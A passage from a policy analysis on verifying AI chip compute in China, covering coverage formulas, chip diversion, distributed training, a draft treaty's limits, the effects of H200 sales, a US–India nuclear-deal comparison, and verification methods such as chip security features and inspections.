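| Response takes a year | 45,000 | 98% |
| Chips train at 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation | 65,000 | 97% |
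| Chips sustain only 21% utilisation | 306,000 | 84% |
| China can divert half of its unverified chips | 184,000 | 81% |
| China can divert a fifth of them | 184,000 | 52% |
| The final run is only a fifth of the project's compute | 919,000 | 52% |
| The same capability needs a third as much compute each year, after two years | 20,000 | 99% |

A slower response helps the cheating state because fewer chips can do the same work given more time. Epoch AI found that longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Companies have a reason to keep runs from getting much longer, because a competitor that starts later can use better chips and algorithms and may still finish with a better model. This matters less to a state breaking a ban if the ban is holding everyone else back. Ninety days may therefore be too short an assumption for a verifying state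 with no reliable way to find a hidden cluster.

The right value for chip speed is also debatable. Training at 8-bit precision roughly doubles an H100's speed, and Scher and colleagues combine it with 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a national language model, gives lower utilisation figures, with an average of about 21% and a peak of 31%. Utilisation would probably be lower still on Ascends, which lose more of their peak speed in training than Nvidia's chips do. A verifying state should probably assume good engineering, since the buyer state would put its best people on a secret frontier project.

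Civilian demand limits diversion, at least in normal times. The Council on Foreign Relations expects China's shortage of AI chips to get worse, and in a shortage every chip moved to a secret project leaves a company with less. But chips do many things besides serving users. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research in 2025. Worldwide, the five frontier developers with the most compute probably use less than half of the total, and much of the rest goes to smaller developers, recommendation systems and models for images, video and biology. A government could take over research clusters for 90 days while leaving chatbots running. China's government decides how much disruption to accept, so it would be risky for the United States to rely on a low value of *a*. The value could also rise if civilian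 users got other chips.

Experiments add to the compute a violation needs, but they may not make the violation harder to hide. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs, and found a similar pattern at other labs. If the final run is a fifth of the total, the whole project needs 919,000 chips for 90 days. But most experiments are far below the threshold, so the developer could run them openly on verified chips as legal research, or spread them over the years before the final run. The verifying state can count the experiments' compute as part of what a violator must hide only if its rules cover experiments too.

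The state needs more chips if it wants to run inference on one model while training the next one. If it trains one model and then runs it, the same chips can do both jobs.

Algorithmic progress has the largest effect over time. Scher and colleagues cite a historical estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. Suppose two governments start with a threshold of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. One lowers it at that rate to keep preventing a particular capability, while the other raises it to keep up with the frontier. After a year, Huawei's 2026 output has increased China's stock to 2.8 million H100e. The first government's threshold has fallen to 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, which requires 98% coverage. If the frontier grows fivefold, the second government's threshold has risen to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which requires 67%.

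Several assumptions can also change together. Required coverage is 99% if training is 8-bit at 50% utilisation and the response time is a year, because 16,000 chips are then enough to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It is zero if utilisation is 21%, only half of the unverified chips can be diverted, and the final run makes up only a fifth of the project. A reasonable analyst could defend either set of assumptions, so anyone who quotes a coverage requirement should state the assumptions behind it.

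### Whether scattered chips can be added together

The formula adds up unverified chips wherever they are. If training had to take place in one data centre, only the largest unverified site would matter. Epoch AI puts Alibaba's data centre at Zhangbei at about 130,000 H100e, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, which uses Ascend chips, at about 81,000. In 90 days Zhangbei could perform about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP and Horinger about 2.2 × 10^26. If China had no larger site and could not combine sites, it could not reach 5 × 10^26 in 90 days, and the United States would need no coverage for that claim, compared with 90% if China could combine its sites. Whether China can combine sites doesn't matter for a threshold of 10^26, because either site could reach it alone.

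Developers have already trained large models across more than one site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that Google trained the first Gemini models across multiple data centres, while Meta used one or two for Llama 2 and 3. Training across many small sites over ordinary internet connections is harder than joining a few large, well-connected ones, and there is less evidence that it works. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to regulate AI through chips, cites a study that calls such training "potentially feasible" and reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents. LongCat has 1.6 trillion. The same study says it is unclear whether these methods can keep up with the frontier.

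A state could use scattered training even if it were inefficient, as long as it could afford it. Scher and Thiergart consider a run on 100,000 H100s split between 20 data centres, and argue that a state could easily pay for it even if it cost 30% more than a run at one site. The 30% is only an example, and they based their view on a quick reading of the research, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact number. A 30% penalty would raise the chips needed for 5 × 10^26 FLOP from 184,000 to 239,000, and lower the required coverage from 90% to 87%. With almost all of China's 1.9 million H100e unverified, scattered training would have to waste about nine-tenths of its compute before the total fell short of 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

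According to the review, the political scientist Mueller argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require control over all distributed computing. This goes too far for runs of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which still need a very large number of specialised chips, but it is more persuasive for small thresholds. The review warns that if scattered training keeps improving, outsiders could lose the ability to detect frontier runs physically within a decade. A cautious verifying state should add dispersed chips together now and apply only a small discount for any loss of efficiency.

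### The draft treaty's limits

MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025 sets much lower limits. It would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, which is one five-hundredth of Grok 4. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Post-training above 10^23 FLOP would also be illegal, and the draft counts any further training of a model that existed before the treaty as post-training. With the original assumptions, the formula gives:

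| Limit | FLOP | Chips needed (H100e) | Required coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on training | 10^24 | 367 | 99.98% |
| Ban on post-training | 10^23 | 37 | 99.998% |
| Start of monitoring | 10^22 | 4 | 99.9998% |

No verifying state could establish coverage this precisely. The estimate of smuggled chips alone is uncertain by more than a million, which is thousands of times the number that would matter. The draft therefore aims to cover every cluster larger than 16 H100e rather than a percentage of compute. Each country would have to find these clusters within 120 days and place them in declared facilities, where inspectors would check their use. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory.

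Clusters of up to 16 H100e could stay outside these facilities. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the monitoring level and two years to reach the level at which training is banned. They chose the cutoff partly because few individuals own that much hardware, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and because smaller clusters are harder to find. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026), also from MIRI, finds that scattered small sites could together pass the training limit, though less efficiently as the run grows. The treaty's threshold therefore depends on stopping owners from combining small clusters as well as on finding large ones.

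Scher and colleagues put the training ban slightly below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP that DeepSeek used for its V3 model, to leave room for better algorithms. If algorithms improve threefold each year, that margin lasts about a year. Their draft therefore also bans much research into AI algorithms. They expect verification to last only a few years without this ban, because ordinary consumer computers would become powerful enough to be dangerous.

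### Military systems too small to exclude

Even these limits would leave room for much useful military work. The PLA laboratory that wanted to model radar and infrared signatures sought sixteen H100s, and that is the largest cluster MIRI's draft would allow to go undeclared. In 90 days those chips could perform about 4 × 10^22 FLOP. The draft would require the laboratory to report a training run that size, but inspectors would have to rely on the laboratory's honesty or find the chips some other way.

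Civilian projects give an idea of what a national government could do with a little more compute. EngGPT2 took 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, which 21 H100e could perform in 90 days under the original assumptions. *Thomson* (2026) describes a project that adapted existing models for "sovereign" use, under a country's own control. Its larger model took about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly five times the draft treaty's limit on post-training. By the formula, this would need 170 H100e for 90 days. The developers achieved much better utilisation than the assumed 35% and used about 88,000 hours of B200 time, so a single server rack with 72 Blackwell chips could do the same work in less than two months. An earlier step, which changed the values of a smaller model, took only 49 chip-hours.

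To rule out a project the size of Thomson, the United States would need to cover 99.99% of the rival's compute, and to rule out one the size of EngGPT2, it would need to cover 99.999%. At that level, missing one rack would invalidate the claim. Better chip features would not help, since the laboratory could use any sufficiently fast hardware that lacks them.

Baker and colleagues deliberately leave projects this small out of their verification scheme, partly so that governments can regulate frontier AI without intruding on smaller activities. Negotiators could still agree to prohibit a particular small system, such as a targeting model, but they would need evidence of compliance from people, documents or the weapons themselves, because counting chips could not provide it.

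### Comparing the rival's hidden compute with one's own

Some governments care less about whether a rival can pass a fixed threshold than about whether it can catch up. This is a comparative claim, and it is much easier to support. If V is the verifying state's own compute and r is the largest acceptable ratio between the rival's uncovered compute and V, then r × V takes the place of N:

required coverage = 1 − (r × V) ÷ (a × S).

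Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States. That share of a world total of 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 is about 14.4 million. China's whole stock of 1.9 million was about 13% of the American total. Washington would therefore need no verification to keep China's uncovered compute below 15% of the American total. It would need 24% coverage for a limit of 10%, and 62% for a limit of 5%. The uncertainty about smuggling also matters less here. Even with 1.6 million smuggled H100e, the top of Epoch AI's interval, China's stock would have been about 20% of the American total.

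National totals can exaggerate the American lead, because no single American developer has 14.4 million chips. Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI lab and 615,000 for xAI. If the Chinese government had put all of China's chips into one project, that project would have had slightly more compute than OpenAI. With only the smuggled chips, it would have had slightly more than xAI. OpenAI also uses about half its compute for inference, which leaves about 870,000 H100e for research. To rule out a hidden Chinese project with that much research compute, the United States would need 54% coverage.

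The largest US site is also much bigger than the largest Chinese one. Epoch AI projected that xAI's Colossus 2 data centre in Tennessee would reach 1.1 million H100e in July 2026. At that size it could perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about 15 days, while Zhangbei would need about 127. The United States could therefore respond to a hidden Chinese run by starting its own months later and still finish first, provided it had kept its chips ready and was willing to race.

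The comparative claim should become easier to support if American compute keeps growing faster than China's. A hidden cluster of 184,000 H100e was about 1.3% of the American total at the end of 2025. If that total tripled in a year, as the world's did in 2025, the same cluster would be 0.4% of it. But the cluster could still perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, and better algorithms would let it train a more capable model with the same compute.

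A large American stock of AI chips therefore gives some protection against falling behind, but much less against a rival training a specific dangerous model, because that could take far fewer chips than the United States owns.

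## Working out whether selling verified chips frees unverified ones

Selling verified chips to a state can change how it uses its unverified ones. If ByteDance moved a chatbot from Huawei's Ascends to new H200s, the Ascends could be used for other work, including military work. But with the H200s, ByteDance might also buy fewer Ascends or smuggled chips. Whether the sale leaves China with more or less compute for sensitive projects depends on which effect is larger.

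### The substitution formula

Suppose V verified chips arrive, measured in H100e. A share s of them takes over commercial work from unverified chips, and the rest do commercial work that would not otherwise have happened. Purchases or production of unverified chips fall by a share d of V. The capacity available for sensitive work is the unverified compute that commercial users leave over, so it changes by

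(s − d) × V.

This example sets V at 200,000, about the most Beijing was considering last summer. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites a July report that total approvals could be fewer than 200,000 H200s. If s is 0.6, commercial users vacate 120,000 unverified chips. If d is 0.2, China ends up with 40,000 fewer unverified chips than it would have had without the sale. The net gain for sensitive work is 80,000 chips, enough for a training run of about 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 35% utilisation.

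Coverage of China's 1.9 million H100e rises from zero to about 10%, and uncovered compute falls to 1.86 million H100e. Neither measure reflects how busy the unverified chips are, so both improve even though China has more chips free for secret projects.

The table shows the change in capacity for sensitive work when V is 200,000.

| | d = −0.2 | d = 0 | d = 0.2 | d = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.2 | +80,000 | +40,000 | 0 | −80,000 |
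| s = 0.6 | +160,000 | +120,000 | +80,000 | 0 |
| s = 1 | +240,000 | +200,000 | +160,000 | +80,000 |

The sale reduces capacity for sensitive work only if d is larger than s. A negative d means the sale leads China to buy or make more unverified chips, for example because Beijing requires companies to order domestic chips along with their H200s.

China's chip shortage probably keeps s low at first, because a company with more customers than it can serve will tend to run its H200s alongside its Ascends. But s also depends on policy, since the government could take over a company's Ascends and let the H200s replace them. A cautious verifying state would therefore assume that s is close to 1.

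The formula matters most if Beijing wants to protect its civilian users. If it would take every unverified chip for a secret project regardless of the effect on them, it could already use all 1.9 million, and the sale would reduce that number by 40,000. The H200s would still make such a project less disruptive to civilians, because some chatbots could keep running on them.

Counting one chip as replacing another is also a simplification. Because Ascends train more slowly than their H100e rating suggests, moving their training to 120,000 H200s could free Ascends rated at 190,000 to 240,000 H100e. The freed Ascends would be no better at secret training than the H200s that replaced them, but they could run finished models at closer to their rated speed.

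### Why sales might displace many unverified chips

Nvidia has long argued that sales to China hold back its Chinese competitors. Jensen Huang, who led the company until November 2026, said in April that "to concede that market" would be a disservice to the United States, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Wang and Delach write that Huang and David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, expected Chinese companies that built on American chips to become dependent on American software, which would make it expensive to switch to Huawei later.

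Many Chinese commentators agree with Huang that selling the H200 in China would take customers from domestic chipmakers, and they want to keep it out for that reason. Wang and Delach found articles in state media arguing that imported chips would draw customers away just when domestic chipmakers need large orders and feedback from users. This agreement is some evidence that d could be substantial in an open market, though Nvidia and supporters of China's chip industry both have an interest in saying so.

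If orders for Huawei's Ascend AI chips fell, Huawei might also use some of that manufacturing capacity for phones, and China would make fewer unverified AI chips. Yu Chengdong, a senior Huawei executive, has said that China's advanced chip plants cannot meet the needs of both phones and AI, according to 虎嗅网's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), a Chinese article whose title means roughly "Huawei doesn't have enough AI chips to sell".

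The effect could also build over time. Suppose a sale of 200,000 H200s cost Chinese chipmakers enough revenue to lower their output by 40,000 H100e a year. After three years China would have 120,000 fewer unverified chips, which would cancel the 120,000 that the sale freed at the start. This is probably the best verification argument for sales, but it only works if the lost orders slow Chinese production for years.

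For smuggled chips, the argument depends on price. Epoch AI notes that they can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. A buyer who can get an H200 legally, with a warranty, has little reason to pay that much for a smuggled one.

### Why the displacement might be small

Chinese chipmakers currently seem able to sell everything they make. Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, has said that Ascend supply falls far short of domestic demand, and has urged suppliers to work faster and produce more. Liang (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, reported in August that the 910C had sold out and that domestic chips still could not fully replace the H200. If one customer switches to Nvidia while others are waiting, another buyer takes the chips that customer would have bought, so output stays the same and d is close to zero.

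Prices are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) summarises a Reuters report that Huawei had raised the quoted price of its Ascend 950DT card to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), 20% to 50% more than two months earlier. Rising memory costs explain at least part of the increase, so the increase alone doesn't show that demand exceeds supply. It does support the view that memory is the main limit on output, and H200 sales don't affect that limit.

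Even if private demand weakened, the state could replace it. Beijing already steers state-funded data centres towards Chinese chips, and Wang and Delach put its subsidies to the chip industry at up to $70 billion. They also report that Beijing considered attaching a quota of domestic chips to every H200 order. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) describe reports of a "70:30" purchase ratio. Companies that bought 200,000 H200s would have to order about 467,000 Chinese chips if the 70 refers to domestic chips, or about 86,000 if it refers to foreign ones.

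Such a quota would make d negative if it led companies to buy chips that would not otherwise have been made. While Chinese chips are sold out, the quota would mostly change who gets them. It could have more effect later if it guaranteed chipmakers enough sales to justify building new factories.

Huang and Sacks's argument also depends on Chinese companies trusting that the supply will continue. Washington halted H20 sales in April 2025 without warning, and Wang and Delach found Chinese commentators citing this as a reason not to depend on Nvidia again. A company that expects another halt will keep ordering Ascends even while it buys H200s. Developers may also be growing less dependent on Nvidia's software, since DeepSeek has released tools that let them use one programming interface for both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

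Tang and Tran conclude that H200 sales do not appear to be changing China's push for its own chips, and may temporarily fill a gap while domestic production grows. They add that each extra layer of monitoring gives a country more reason to rely on chips it controls. Verification features could therefore reduce d. A buyer might replace its smuggled chips with ordinary H200s, but keep the smuggled chips if the H200s sent reports to Washington.

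### What happened when sales opened and closed

The H20 and H200 sales offer a rough test. China legally bought almost $18 billion of H20s between 2024 and April 2025, but smuggling grew over the same period. This is not surprising, since the H20 was much slower than the chips smugglers were selling.

The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July 2025, after Washington stopped H20 sales. Epoch AI converts this to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e, which is roughly the compute China had been getting from H20s each quarter. The ban may have pushed some buyers towards smugglers. But the most popular smuggled chip was the B200, which had only recently become available, so smuggling would probably have increased anyway.

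The best evidence that legal sales displace smuggled chips comes from July 2025, when the US lifted its ban on H20 sales to China and, according to Epoch AI, grey-market demand appeared to fall. But China then restricted H20 imports, and Epoch AI could not tell whether the grey market recovered.

Smuggled chips remained expensive despite the H200 sales of 2026. By the end of October, after the first licensed deliveries, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market. According to AsiaOne's source, this was about three times the price a year earlier. A server with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. Legal sales may have kept prices from rising further, but they left many buyers unsatisfied.

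Orders for domestic chips kept growing too, even at ByteDance, one of the first companies to receive licensed H200s. In June, Reuters reported that the chipmaker Iluvatar CoreX expected to deliver at least 50,000 chips to ByteDance this year, mainly for inference. By September the figure was 100,000, and Iluvatar was handing over some GPUs it had planned to use itself, according to *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价*, from the Chinese news site 观察者网. DeepSeek has reportedly ordered 160,000 Ascend 950DTs for a data centre in Inner Mongolia. AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026) values the order at $2.56 billion, or $16,000 a chip. That is less than half the price Huawei was quoting in September, so at least one of the figures is doubtful.

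None of this shows that d is zero. The 40,000 to 96,000 H200s that Nvidia probably sold are equivalent to only 5% to 11% of Huawei's estimated output for 2026. Even if each had replaced an Ascend, the lost sales would have been hard to see in a market growing this fast. A larger test may not come soon, since AsiaOne reports that Nvidia's sales forecast includes no more of these chips.

Chinese companies have other legal options. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful product that complies with export rules, at a combined list price of more than $35 billion. If H200s replaced some of these orders, China would have fewer unverified chips, but Huawei would not have lost any sales.

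Chips rented abroad raise the same question as chips sold to China, because commercial work that runs in Malaysia leaves chips in China free. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that on 16 November the US government issued rules requiring overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users. If the rules drive customers away, some of their work will return to China and occupy unverified chips there, leaving less capacity for sensitive work unless the companies buy more domestic or smuggled chips. Tang and Tran warn that restricting rentals could increase smuggling in this way.

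### The US–India nuclear deal

Governments had almost the same argument about uranium 20 years ago. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries then largely cut off nuclear trade with India. In July 2005 George W. Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced a plan to resume that trade. India would separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and put the civilian ones under international safeguards. In return, it could buy foreign reactors and fuel.

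India published its separation plan in March 2006. It had 22 power reactors in operation or under construction, and agreed to place 14 of them under safeguards by 2014. Six of the 14 were already under safeguards or due to be, because foreign countries had supplied them. The plan would raise the safeguarded share of India's power-reactor capacity from 19% to 65%, but the other eight power reactors, a fast breeder reactor and the reactors that made plutonium for weapons would remain outside safeguards.

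Critics objected that imported uranium could help India's weapons programme without entering a military facility, because running civilian reactors on foreign fuel would free India's own uranium for bombs. Some Indian supporters of the deal saw this as an advantage. K. Subrahmanyam, a leading Indian strategist, wrote in December 2005 that India should classify as many reactors as possible as civilian and "conserve our native uranium fuel for weapons-grade plutonium production".

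The physicists Zia Mian, A. H. Nayyar, R. Rajaraman and M. V. Ramana worked out the numbers in *Fissile Materials in South Asia and the Implications of the U.S.-India Nuclear Deal* (2006). They estimated that India mined less than 300 tons of uranium a year and needed about 475:

| Use of domestic uranium | Tons a year |
|---|---|
| Power reactors outside safeguards | 430 |
| Reactors making plutonium for weapons | 35 |
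| Uranium enrichment | 10 |

India was covering a uranium shortfall of at least 175 tons from a stockpile that was running out. The deal would let it import fuel for eight reactors that had depended on domestic uranium. Each uses roughly 30 tons a year, so imports could replace up to about 240 tons a year once all eight were running. Much of this would first go to closing the shortfall.

The calculation also covered how India could use spare uranium to make weapons-grade plutonium in an ordinary power reactor. The operator would remove the fuel after about a seventh of its normal time, before unwanted forms of plutonium build up, so the reactor would use about seven times as much fuel. One of India's smaller power reactors outside safeguards would need up to 190 extra tons of uranium a year. It could produce about 200 kg of weapons-grade plutonium a year, enough for around 40 bombs at 5 kg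 each, compared with about 30 kg a year from India's existing production reactors.

Ashley Tellis, who advised the US government on the deal, replied in *Atoms for War?* (2006) that uranium did not limit India's arsenal. India had reserves of about 78,000 tons, and its shortage came from a temporary lack of mines and mills. He calculated that India could have made more than 2,000 additional weapons without importing anything, and argued that its small arsenal reflected a political choice. Mian and his colleagues described what India would be able to do, so both analyses could be right.

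Exporting countries approved the trade in September 2008. The Indian reactors that had been running at about half capacity for lack of fuel were running at about 80% by 2012–13. Much of the imported uranium therefore produced extra electricity rather than freeing domestic uranium for other uses, which corresponds to a low s. India also kept mining and opened a large new mine at Tummalapalle, so imports did not obviously reduce domestic production.

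India's arsenal has grown, but much more slowly than the critics' calculation would have allowed. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, estimated it at 60 to 70 warheads in 2008 and about 180 in early 2025. Outside estimates of India's weapons-grade plutonium have risen from about 500 kg in 2006 to about 700 kg. If India had converted one power reactor in 2009, it could have made around 3,000 kg by now. The evidence favours Tellis, but the plutonium estimates are largely based on the assumption that only the known production reactors make material for weapons, and foreign inspectors can't visit the eight power reactors to check.

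The possibility had political effects even though India apparently did not use it. Pakistan's nuclear command said in April 2006 that the deal would let India produce much more material for weapons, and promised to maintain its own deterrent. Pakistan later cited the deal when it blocked talks on a treaty to end production of such material.

Tellis's reply applies to chips when the sensitive user already has enough. If the PLA can get all the chips it wants for small projects, as Nvidia's spokesman suggested, freeing another 80,000 makes little difference to it. Freeing chips matters more for secret frontier training, where China is short of compute. Chips also differ from uranium because a reactor burns its fuel and needs more each year. An exporter who stops uranium shipments can eventually force a choice between electricity and bombs, but a delivered H200 can keep doing commercial work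 for years after sales end.

### Copying models and data to unverified chips

China could also benefit from verified chips without moving any work off its unverified ones. A trained model is a file that its owner can copy to any computer. Under Beijing's reported policy, companies would train models on Nvidia H200s and use Chinese chips for inference, which requires copying each finished model to the Chinese chips.

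Copying a model is easy. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters, the size of Meituan's LongCat 2.0, takes up about 1.6 terabytes at one byte per parameter. A connection of 10 gigabits per second can transfer that in about 21 minutes.

A copied model saves the recipient most of the computation. Adapting the larger of the Thomson models took about 2% of the estimated computation for pre-training Kimi K3. A military laboratory that received a model like K3 and adapted it on a similar scale would need unverified chips only for the adaptation.

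This also changes the coverage that a training limit requires. Suppose an agreement bans runs above 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A company openly and legally trains a model with 4 × 10^26 FLOP on verified chips, and a secret project continues training a copy with another 10^26. The model reaches the prohibited level, but the secret part needs only 37,000 unverified chips for 90 days, compared with 184,000 for the whole run. With China's stock at 1.9 million chips, required coverage rises from 90% to 98%. Negotiators could respond by counting all the computation used to train a model's ancestors toward its limit, or by setting a lower limit for further training of existing models, as MIRI's draft treaty does.

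Synthetic data, meaning text or other examples that one model generates to train another, can pass on the first model's abilities without a copy of that model. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, mostly generated with its R1 reasoning model, to train smaller models from other companies. One with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained a model of the same size by large-scale reinforcement learning, it solved 47%. A laboratory with few unverified chips could benefit in the same way from data produced by a much larger verified cluster.

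Research results are even smaller. A team might use thousands of verified chips to find out which model design trains fastest, then email the answer to the secret project. The project could skip those experiments and save its unverified chips for the final training run.

### What controls on outgoing data could stop

The verifying state could ask for limits on how much data leaves a verified data centre. AI companies already have reason to restrict outgoing data to prevent theft of their models. If a training cluster could send out only 50 gigabytes a day, copying a 1.6-terabyte model would take 32 days, and inspectors would have some chance of noticing. The cluster could still report its progress and receive new data at full speed.

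A limit like this works much less well for a cluster that serves customers. A cluster that generates a trillion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, sends out around 4 terabytes of text daily, which is more than the size of the model. So inspectors would have to check what the traffic contained. They could record it in a form that keeps the contents secret, then rerun a random sample of the requests to see whether the declared model gives the same answers. This could expose a model hidden among ordinary replies, but it requires use verification and a secure place to do the checking.

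Protecting a model from thieves also differs from verification in who wants the protection. A company that fears theft will guard its own cables and storage devices. Under an agreement, the company or its government may want to move the model out of the building, which they control. Inspectors would have to account for every connection and every disk that leaves, which is far more intrusive than checking a chip's location.

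Even perfect control of large files would leave several routes open. Engineers can remember what worked and use it elsewhere. A military user can pay for a commercial service and save the answers as training data. Many Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download. The H200 licence conditions that Tang and Tran describe restrict who may use the chips but do not limit the models trained with them. A ban on moving models to other chips would also stop companies from serving their own customers on Ascend chips.

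A verifying state that can check how verified chips are used would probably do better to control what companies train on them than to try to keep the trained models on those chips. It could test each large model before release and assume that the armed forces will be able to use any model that passes. It could not test a model that a secret project had trained further on unverified chips.

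## Extending verification to domestic, smuggled and already installed chips

Verifying every new export would not cover the 1.9 million H100e that China already owned at the end of 2025, or the chips Huawei has made since. To support a claim about hidden training, the United States would have to verify many of those chips too. The five main ways to do this all need China's cooperation.

| Method | Chips it reaches | What it can show | What China must permit | Time needed |
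|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in Chinese chips | Future Ascends and similar chips | Use | Foreign study of its chip designs and factories | Several years |
| Network taps and power sensors | Any chip in a declared data centre | Use, roughly | Foreign-vetted devices next to its chips | Months to about three years |
| Registration and inspection | Any declared chip | Location and number | Visits, counts and cameras | Days for large sites, up to two years for small ones |
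| Factory and memory monitoring | Chips made after it begins | Total output | Inspectors at chip and memory plants | Depends on access to the plants |
| Amnesty or buy-back | Smuggled chips whose owners come forward | Existence and location | Owners dealing openly with inspectors | Depends on the owners |

### Security features in Chinese chips

Baker and colleagues list Huawei among the companies that have built or announced a version of Confidential Computing, which keeps data encrypted while a chip works on it and lets the chip sign a statement about the software it is running. A related feature, secure boot, allows a chip to start only software with an approved signature. Together, these features could let a chip issue a signed certificate for each job, recording which code and data produced which model. If no job could run without a certificate, this would amount to use verification.

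Washington would be relying on the signature of a chip that Huawei designed and a Chinese factory made, and a hidden circuit in that chip could sign false certificates. *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), by an Oxford-led group including Harack and Trager, concludes that nobody can check the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

Inspectors could take apart a random sample of chips, which would destroy them. If 300 chips all matched the published design, inspectors could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the batch differed from it, because 0.99^300 is about 5%. But 1% of Huawei's estimated output for 2026 is about 15,000 chips. Inspectors might also miss an alteration, because researchers have built backdoors by changing only the chemical treatment of a few transistors, which leaves the chip's layout unchanged.

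Even an honestly made chip may be easy to hack. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who defeated an Intel security chip with a laptop in 2020, and 55 flaws in comparable Intel and AMD technology that became known in 2024. A manufacturer usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

The features would also arrive late. Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to develop versions that could withstand attacks by a competent state. Suppose every Ascend made from January 2029 had them, and Huawei made 1 million H100e a year from 2027. China would already own about 4.8 million H100e of older chips by January 2029, if it had retired none. After a full year of producing chips with the features, only 17% of China's total would be covered.

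### Taps and sensors on existing chips

Baker and colleagues see separate devices as the best way to adapt existing hardware. Engineers can design these devices purely for security and replace them if they turn out to be flawed. The devices also work beside a chip that the verifying state doesn't trust.

A network tap copies some of the data that passes between chips or servers. Training produces much heavier traffic between chips than serving a chatbot does, so the traffic helps to show which one is happening. The verifying state also uses a power sensor to estimate how much arithmetic the chips did, and compares the estimate with the jobs their owner declared. It would be suspicious if the chips used more power or time than those jobs needed. To check that a declared job is real, the verifying state reruns random pieces of it on separate, secure computers and compares the results.

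These checks are all inexact, and Baker and colleagues write that they mostly suit agreements "where significant error bars are acceptable", without putting a percentage on the error. The error would have to be small to rule out a hidden run. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days needs about 184,000 H100e, so even with a sensor on every chip in China, the checks could leave at most 9.7% of the compute unexplained. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, the limit is 1.9%. Adding Huawei's 2026 output lowers these limits to 6.6% and 1.3%.

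Random errors matter less because they largely cancel out over thousands of chips. A cheating owner would look for an error that always runs in the same direction. For example, it could declare an inefficient program that should take 100 hours, run a better version in 80, and use the other 20 for something else. To catch this, the verifying state needs to know how fast the job could have run, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem.

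Small error margins may also require one device for every chip. China's legal imports and Huawei's output through 2025 come to about 3.2 million chips, excluding smuggled ones. One sensor per rack would be much cheaper but less precise. Starting with the fastest chips would make sense. If a Huawei 910C counts as two 910Bs, fitting devices to all 650,000 of the 910Cs would cover about 480,000 H100e. Fitting them to all 1.5 million H20s would cover less than half as much.

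The best taps would read all traffic between chips, but Baker and colleagues note that this means redesigning proprietary equipment very close to the chip. Taps further away capture less, and they are useless on encrypted traffic unless the owner shares the key. The owner also has to worry that a tap is a spying device. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use simple, public designs, that the owner take apart random samples, and that the taps have no connection to the internet.

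Harack and colleagues think focused work could produce devices of this general kind in as little as several months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates one to two years to develop a secure processor in a tamper-proof case, plus about a year to mass-produce and install it. Under either estimate, the devices can be fitted only to chips that have already been found.

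### Registering and inspecting data centres

Inspectors can count Ascend chips as easily as Nvidia chips, and they need no new technology. MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of its verification research says countries could start inspections almost immediately. The obstacle is political, since foreign inspectors would need to enter the buildings.

MIRI's draft treaty has the most detailed scheme. Each country would keep a register of its clusters above 16 H100e, listing the type, number, location and serial numbers of the chips and how they are connected. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so that an owner could not write off chips and then repair them in secret.

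Inspectors could check a random sample of chips rather than every one. At a site with 100,000 chips, picking 300 at random and finding all 300 would give 95% confidence that fewer than 1,000 were missing. Owners could try to cheat by moving the same chips from site to site ahead of the inspectors. Cameras, simultaneous visits and identifiers that are hard to forge would make this much more difficult.

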